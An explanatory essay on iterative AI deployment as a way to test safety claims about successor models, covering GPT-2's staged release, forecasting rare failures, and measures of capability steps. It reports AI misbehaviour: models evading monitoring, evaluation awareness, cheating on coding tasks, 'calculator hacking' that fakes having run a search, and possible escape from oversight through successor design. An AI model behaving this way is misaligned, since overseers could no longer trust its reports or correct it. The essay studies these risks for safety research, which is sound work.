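# Iterative deployment as a way to test safety claims about the next AI system

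## What is iterative deployment, and where did the idea come from?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in a series of modest capability increases and using what developers learn from each release to prepare the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traces the practice to its handling of a language model in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Ten years* (2025) that the approach was controversial at first and has since "become the industry standard". The practice appeals partly as a general precaution. More specifically, a developer who has studied one system closely may be able to make checkable claims about the next, provided the next is only a little more capable.

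### Terms

Most of these systems are language models, programs that use a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn input text into output text. Training sets these parameters. A computer predicts the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks or shape how it responds to people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer.

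A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as write a working program or find a flaw in someone else's. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. When a developer follows one model with a more capable one, the new model is called the successor, and the increase in capability is called the step.

Alignment is separate from capability and concerns whether a model's behaviour fits what people want from it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls any behaviour misaligned if it is "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". A model able to write malicious software might refuse every request for it, or might write some unasked while pursuing another task, but its capability is the same in both cases.

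A company can release a model in several ways. It can publish the model's weights, which are in practice its parameters, and after that anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, so it can still change the model or switch it off. But the weights of a hosted model can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

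Companies often use a model internally before releasing it to the public, a practice called internal deployment. Some writers reserve the term for models that only the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit because most concerns about internal use are the same whether or not the public also has the model. The wider sense suits this subject better. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used recent models internally before releasing them, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Internal use carries its own risks because companies often run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that an internal research system might be able to run code on company servers, which an external chatbot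 cannot do.

A safety claim is a statement about a system's future conduct or risk that a test could show to be false. An example is "The next model will not disable its monitoring software when it works unsupervised on our code." "The next model will be safe" is too vague to qualify until someone says what would count against it. Claims about a successor are harder to support than claims about a model already in use, because the evidence comes from the predecessor and the developer assumes that the successor will resemble it.

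### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write about a page of coherent text on a subject the user chose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version less than a tenth the size instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The next day, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic researchers on language processing had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was after publicity.

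The plan to release in stages came later. In May OpenAI published a larger version and introduced the term "staged release", meaning gradually releasing a family of models so that people could assess each one before the next came out. The sequence ended on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's earlier count | What came with it |
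|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Announcement of the full model, which OpenAI withheld |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Early results from outside partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Each release had two to three times as many parameters as the one before. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases allowed time for risk analysis, and that findings from the smaller models informed what OpenAI did with the larger ones. Four outside institutions studied the models under legal agreements. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model,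 could still change its plan for the largest one.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported that researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The company also monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

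GPT-2's staged release was an unusual trial run for checking successors, because OpenAI had built all four sizes before it released any of them. Its partners were studying the full model while the public had only smaller ones. The stages therefore informed a decision about publication, but nothing learned from the 124-million-parameter version could change how OpenAI had trained the 1.5-billion-parameter one. OpenAI also didn't control the pace alone. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

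### A strategy for AGI, 2023

Four years later, OpenAI made the practice part of its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with them to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. In such a scenario, people have no chance to discover that a system is dangerous until they first put it to real use.

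OpenAI's reasons were mostly about society. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and harms, and put regulation in place while the stakes were still low. The company also distrusted planning in advance, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. But it would significantly change its plans if the balance of good and harm from deployment shifted. It also thought that independent review before training future systems might at some point become important.

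OpenAI did most of the work of making GPT-4 before it could learn from the public's use of ChatGPT, so its schedule departed from the simple picture of releasing a system, learning from it and then building the next. Greg Brockman, the company's president, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later on an older model, GPT-3.5, and held GPT-4 back until March 2023. Public use of ChatGPT could still affect how OpenAI refined and launched GPT-4.

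In April 2023, Brockman proposed deploying AI systems in much smaller steps (quoted in Willison, 2023). He argued that early and frequent contact with reality helps catch prediction errors, and that it would be easy to create "a continuum of incrementally-better AIs" by deploying successive checkpoints of one training run. He contrasted this with OpenAI's practice of releasing major upgrades infrequently.

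A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved partway through training. Neighbouring checkpoints normally share a design and training method and differ mainly in how much training they have had, so a developer can make the step between releases smaller by choosing checkpoints closer together. Releasing successive checkpoints is the purest form of iterative deployment. The developer could study one checkpoint, write down what it expects of the next, and then check whether it was right. If the next checkpoint misbehaved, there would be few possible causes other than the extra training.

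The scheme is harder to apply in practice. A raw checkpoint needs post-training before it becomes a product, and that can change its behaviour too. A new training run with a new method also breaks the continuum, even if the developer divided the old run into very small steps. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports a related doubt from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager thought that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, which might not be practical for OpenAI because some of its systems could differ significantly from anything it had deployed before.

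### The continuous world, 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It had come to see the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, which calls for a different kind of caution.

The argument for iterative deployment assumes continuity, meaning that capability rises without large jumps when its inputs, such as computing power and research effort, rise gradually. In a continuous world, the next system is a modest extension of the current one, so the way to make it safe is to learn from the one already in use, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". In a discontinuous world, the system that matters arrives by a jump, and developers can learn little about it from today's systems. They can only practise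 by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need, which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2.

OpenAI warned against assuming "alignment by default" and did not claim that good behaviour carries over from one model to the next. It described insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. So even on OpenAI's account, developers can use these insights to decide what to test in the next model, but they still have to test it. The case for small steps has to be that they make those tests easier to design and less dangerous to fail.

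In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted iterative deployment for the time being but did not accept the premise. He listed GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, among the plausible jumps that had already happened. He worried about points at which precautions that used to work stop working.

### Brundage's objection

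Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research and second author of the 2019 report on GPT-2, disputed this history. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally, sharing lessons at each step, and that this was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He said that none of the caution had been based on a belief that AGI would arrive in a jump.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI's stated worries then were disinformation, impersonation and spam, and using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones is close to a definition of iterative deployment. But the documents don't show that OpenAI planned a staged release from the outset. The February announcement promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the May release as a revision of OpenAI's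 stance. Altman has since accepted part of Brundage's account. In *Our principles* (2026), he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 document treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

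In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused, but it could say this only after nine months of monitoring. In February nobody knew whether people would misuse the model. Mowshowitz defends OpenAI's original caution on the same grounds, and adds that iterative deployment is worth having only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. If a test of a successor is inconclusive, a developer that releases by default will release the model, while one that must first show the model is safe will withhold it.

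### Three purposes

Supporters claim several benefits for iterative deployment, and the claims need different evidence.

One purpose, which Altman usually puts first, is to let society adapt, as people form intuitions about the technology and institutions change alongside it. This takes time and a system that the public can use, and it would have some value even if the developer learned nothing. Another purpose is to learn about misuse, which depends on having real users, some of them hostile, because laboratory testing can only partly reproduce what they come up with.

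Iterative deployment can also test safety claims. The developer commits to a prediction of how the next model will behave, then checks whether it was right. The deployment need not be public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how limited internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. For this kind of testing to work, the change between models must be small enough that evidence about the old one is relevant to the new one, and the developer must have a chance to act if the claim turns out false.

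These purposes can conflict. A wide release helps society adapt, but it also exposes outsiders to harm if a safety claim fails. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. Success at one purpose is also weak evidence of success at another. A society might adjust well to chatbots without anyone learning whether the next model will resist human control.

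The GPT-2 release is least useful as an example of testing safety claims, because its stages checked what people would do with a text generator, while the harder claims about the next AI system concern what it will do on its own initiative.

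## How is a small step supposed to make a safety claim testable?

Claims about a successor are inferred from models that already exist, which is why *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on how regulators could use safety tests, treats existing and future models separately. If the future model is far more capable than any available now, the inference has to extend far beyond the evidence. Waiting to check the claim until the model exists may be too late.

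In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith describes why it is hard to test whether an advanced AI's motives will stop it from taking control. People who rely on those motives give the AI options that would let it take control, and count on it to reject them. The direct test is to offer the options and watch, but if the AI accepts them, the test has caused the disaster. The critical try is the first use of a system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if it were unsafe.

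Even if each step is small, some system will be the first that could do irreversible harm. But the system before it will have been similar, and people will have studied that one while its failures were still recoverable. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* (2026) argues that every plan for making superhuman AI safe has to extrapolate, because everything people have observed so far comes from a world without such AI. People can make the extrapolation more reliable, or they can extrapolate less far. The essay recommends testing only models slightly more powerful than the last. Ideally, nobody would train a new one until they could show that the current one was adequately aligned and explain why.

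### Predict, build, measure

The procedure has five stages.

1. Study the current model and write down how its successor will behave, with a number and a test that could prove the prediction wrong.
2. Build the successor, keeping the increase in capability small.
3. Let a few people use it under restrictions, for example without a connection to the internet.
4. Run the test.
5. Compare the result with the prediction. If the prediction held, widen access and start again. If it failed, stop and find out why.

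A suitable prediction might be that the successor will try to get round its monitoring in fewer than 20 of 10,000 coding tasks like the ones the developer's staff set now. Writing the prediction down before seeing the results matters because people can convince themselves that they expected almost any result.

The restrictions at the third stage keep a failed prediction from causing an accident. OpenAI has suggested limiting a risky model to trusted users, or releasing only the tools and technologies the model develops. OpenAI's account of its long-running model matches the later stages of the procedure. After the unexpected failures appeared, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

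### A worked example

Suppose a model tries to get around its monitoring in 0.1% of tasks, and this failure rate can at most double with each unit of capability. (How to define such a unit is a separate problem.) After *n* units, the rate is at most 0.1% × 2ⁿ. The limit after one unit is 0.2%, which a developer can test and might accept. After ten units it is 102.4%, which rules out no possible rate because a failure rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

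Measuring after every unit restarts the doubling from the latest result. The measured rates in this table are invented.

| Units ahead of the first model | Limit based on the first model | Rate measured one unit earlier | Limit based on that measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| 10 | 102.4% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

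The developer knows no more than before about how models change, but now relies on that knowledge for only one unit at a time. Each limit covers one model, so the total risk from building all ten has to be assessed separately.

The measurements also have to be precise enough. If the successor completes 1,500 tasks without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.2%. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail once or twice in 1,500 tasks on average, so the developer would more realistically need about 10,000 tasks to show that the rate is below 0.2%.

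The doubling limit is an assumption. A developer might base it on past steps, but the next step could be different. Figures from OpenAI show that such a limit can fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often four successive GPT-5 models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT. The rate more than doubled in six of the 27 changes from one model to the next. For extremist content, it rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

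These are weak grounds for alarm. The rate for extremist content never exceeded 5 in 100,000 responses, and at rates that low, a few responses can produce a large ratio. Releases also differ in how much capability they add, and what users asked for may have changed along with the models. But a developer who had promised "at most double" based on intuition would have been wrong in more than a fifth of these cases.

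### What has to be true

The procedure depends on several premises. The step has to be small, and the developer has to be able to tell that it is. Capability also has to grow smoothly with computing power. If a modest increase in computing power produces a jump in capability, the successor may be five units ahead when the developer's prediction covered only one.

Behaviour must also change no faster than capability, a requirement the doubling limit puts in numbers. We have some reason to expect this, since a successor often shares much of its predecessor's design and training. But suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring and always fails at the last stage. A slight improvement in skill could then let it succeed often.

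The tests have to be informative too. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves without any improvement in the software. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings of its answers has a similar effect, because it rewards the model for mistakes that people systematically overlook. Sometimes nobody knows what to test for. In another example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works, and never thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.

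*When can we trust model evaluations?* suggests that watching a model's behaviour is probably enough to assess its capabilities, but that assessing its alignment is likely to require understanding how it works inside. One reason to worry about behavioural tests is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every conventional test they tried, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

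A failure also has to be survivable, which depends on how much the restricted model can do if its restrictions don't hold. Developers need time to notice the failure and respond. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades, so no short laboratory trial would have exposed the problem. If developers release a new model every few months, they will have released several more before a harm that takes two years to appear shows up.

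Finally, developers have to stop when a test fails. A developer that releases by default could carry out the first four stages perfectly and still gain little safety from them. In Nolan's Fortune article, Brundage accused OpenAI of releasing by default.

Uninformative tests are a more dangerous weakness than a jump in capability, at least if people can still act after the jump. A jump will probably show up in the developer's measurements, and the developer can respond. If the tests are uninformative, the results look good and the developer widens access.

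Wentworth concludes that people probably survive in worlds where trial and error works, so safety research should concentrate on the worlds where it fails. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* replies that people partly determine which kind of world they are in, because they can make trial and error work better by keeping steps small and failures containable. The essay concedes that competition between developers would first have to ease considerably.

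### A chain of systems

In the procedure above, people check every model. But people may be unable to judge the work of systems much more capable than themselves, so some writers imagine a chain in which each checked system helps align the next.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes this approach in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. People would first build AI researchers of roughly human ability that they could trust. Those systems would build and check a slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

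The essay also describes a version that requires less of the first system. Developers train an AI to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, then ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks. Many copies of the 12-month system could work together to grade one 24-month system. Or they could give it problems with known answers, such as forecasting questions about past events, so that a weaker system could grade a stronger one.

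One objection is that many small changes add up to a large one. The essay answers that oversight grows too. As AI systems do more work, that work becomes harder for humans to evaluate, but the systems also put more labour into evaluating it.

This works only if the AI systems do their work honestly. The argument resembles a proof by induction, in that the first system must be trustworthy and every trustworthy system must produce a trustworthy successor. A commenter on the essay objected that this assumes alignment is solved at the start. They pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and asked how people would know whether an AI's changes to its successor were improvements or helped it escape oversight. The essay's author replied that someone does have to align the first system, but that it needn't be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate.

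That reply narrows the problem but doesn't address errors at later steps. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz expects flaws in each system to carry over to the next and calls the plan "a large game of telephone". *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* compares the plan to a space agency that has only wooden rockets and is reassured by its progress from maple to oak. Each improvement is real, but it isn't evidence that anyone will find a material that survives rocket fuel.

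Each new system needs its own tests, and some of them shouldn't depend on the previous system's evaluation. If both systems share a flaw, the previous one may not report it in the new one. Questions with known answers help because people can check the new system's answers themselves, but nobody has known answers about how a system will behave once it has far more power.

### Testing the forecaster

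If a developer predicts a failure rate below 0.2% and measures 0.12%, the claim about that model has passed its test. The result doesn't by itself show that the developer has a good method of prediction, because someone who always predicts "about the same as last time" would have passed too.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes a way to test the method. A developer sees the results of some tests on a model and predicts the results of others without running them, and a judge scores the predictions. The score measures how well the developer understands the model, not how safe it is. A regulator could respond to poor scores by asking for more tests, requiring closer monitoring or blocking release. Chan was unsure that the exercise would be worth the effort, since a developer with doubts about a model could run more tests on it instead.

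Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the main reason to believe a prediction about it is how well earlier predictions turned out. That record only supports predictions about similar steps, so ten accurate forecasts across small steps give little reason to trust a forecast across a large one.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

The best-developed experiments predict how the same model will behave under heavier use. A harmful response that appears once in 100,000 requests will probably not appear in a test with 1,000, but it will appear regularly once the public is sending millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

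The same request to a language model can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. For each request, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability *p* of the harmful answer, even when it was tiny. The highest *p* grew as they tried more requests, and they found that −log *p* for the most dangerous request tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000, then −log *p* in base 10 has gone from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 1.33 for 10,000 requests, or a probability of about 4.6%, and then about 13% for 100,000.

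The researchers had an AI write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested versions of Anthropic's Claude on them. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were much further off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

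Jones and colleagues also tried 100,000 sets of background instructions to see whether any would lead Claude to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probability in this test was off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledged that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it is free to act. They also assumed that later requests would resemble the ones they had tested, but real attackers adapt.

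Measuring a tiny probability by asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it.

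Their results also show that checking a single answer to each question can miss harmful behavior. The small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, but estimates from one set of questions still helped to predict the risk from untried questions.

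### Forecasting the next release

Both of those experiments stayed with one model, but Williams and colleagues worked across successive models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates as forecasts of how often each kind would occur after the new model's public release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model came out.

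Across several releases, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 84% of the cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least half. But on average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Rates had changed by at least half in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

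When models are close together, "no change" is often a good prediction, roughly as the case for small steps would suggest. But it can't anticipate which behaviours will change or what new ones will appear. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers later found that their simulation would have revealed this before release. Yet the simulation underestimated the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimated that without those differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

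The forecasts also came after OpenAI had built GPT-5.4 and could run it, which is later than a true prediction about a successor would come. The experiment therefore tested the move from restricted use to public release. Of the two forecasts, only the "no change" assumption could have been written down before the model existed.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that their method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities. Conversations with an older model may contain few situations in which a new ability could cause harm.

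## How do developers measure the size of a step?

A rule such as "the failure rate at most doubles with each unit of capability" needs a unit, and capability has no natural one. Ideally, one extra unit would mean the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale, as one degree does for temperature. In practice, developers use stand-ins, such as the computing power used to train a model, its test scores, the length of task it can finish or how well it predicts text. The size of the step between the same two models can differ greatly depending on which stand-in is used.

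### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to count but doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. A developer who makes training three times as efficient can build a stronger model with no extra hardware. Effective compute accounts for these gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute.

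A developer estimates the size of a step by training several models with the old method, each with a different amount of compute, and plotting their results on a test. The developer then tests the new model and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to match it. If the new model used three times as much compute as the previous model and a method three times as efficient, the estimate should be about nine times the previous model's compute. The new model is usually stronger than anything the developer built with the old method, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

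Effective compute also doesn't measure what the new model can do. The same fourfold increase might bring slightly better prose or the first useful ability to write malicious software. The measure also leaves out most improvements made after the initial training. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no better way to measure them.

### The early testing intervals

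In the first company safety frameworks, developers used effective compute to decide when to test again. In the original version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from new tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. OpenAI promised the same year to test at every twofold rise. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* as stricter than Anthropic's commitment. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

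Anthropic combined its testing interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5.

This works only if the developer knows how close a model with a given test result is to being dangerous. Anthropic admitted in its published history of the policy (2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while capability rose fairly smoothly, but said it might need proper predictions later.

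How often these rules call for a test depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each rise threefold, for a ninefold rise in total. Doubling that rate would fit two years' worth of progress into one, for a rise of about 81-fold. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of any company's actual pace, but they can be used to convert the old intervals between tests into months.

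| Framework | Rise between tests | Time between tests at 9-fold a year | Time between tests at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2-fold | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4-fold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6-fold | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

At either pace, Anthropic's three-month deadline would have come before the fourfold rise. The company later extended the deadline to six months, after finishing one round of tests three days late and deciding that rushing made the tests worse. With a six-month deadline, the fourfold rule would bring the test forward by about two months at the faster pace and make no difference at the slower one.

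Anthropic and OpenAI have since come to rely more on judgement. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed, which meant a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. The July 2026 version instead requires a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. OpenAI's 2025 framework is based on thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes reports on whether a model has crossed one, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that reaching a "High" threshold triggers security controls and other safeguards, though the framework gives no details of the capability tests.

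I can see why the companies moved away from a number that they could not measure well.

But an outside observer could at least check a fourfold rule against published figures, whereas there is little to check when the company decides what counts as significant. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it wrote that the assessments needed to rule out the threshold for its newest model were "more subjective than we would like".

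### Benchmark indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it can distinguish models only over a limited range of ability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Guessing gives a score of 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The score rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and only 3.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, but these gains don't show the relative size of the two steps, because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum.

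An index combines many benchmarks, so the harder ones can still measure progress once models have mastered the easier ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its Epoch Capabilities Index on a method from exam design called item response theory, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of ability gives 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%, so equal gains in ability produce ever smaller gains in score. Because all the benchmarks are on the same scale, models can be compared even if they took different tests.

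The index is less useful for small steps, which make a safety claim easier to support but are the hardest to measure. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1, with an uncertainty range of 153.0 to 157.2, and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2, with a range of 153.7 to 159.7. The scores differ by about one point and each range is at least four points wide, so the index can't show with any confidence which model is stronger.

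A single score also averages over abilities, some of which matter much more for safety than others. One model might gain two points by getting slightly better at everything, and another by getting much better at breaking into computers. A developer who is concerned about break-ins has to measure that ability separately.

### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) uses a stricter success rate of 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model may finish them much sooner.

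This unit is easier to picture than an index point. But *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in more than length. The short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones often need specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model's horizon could therefore grow because the model learned more about machine learning, even if it got no better at keeping a long project on track.

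The right success rate also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to hand work to a model cares whether it succeeds nearly every time, but even rare successes may matter to someone worried about a dangerous ability. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test for signs that a model could survive and copy itself without human help. The tasks would take an expert two to eight hours, and a model would pass a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate a good deal without much trouble.

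### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers track a more basic measure, how well their models predict text. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's internal measurements as a first step.

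*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, they look up the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding text, such as the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". They then take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. A token that the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69, one it gave 10% contributes 2.30, and one it gave 99% contributes 0.01. A lower loss is better. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

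The first column of figures below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two are calculated from it. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
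|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

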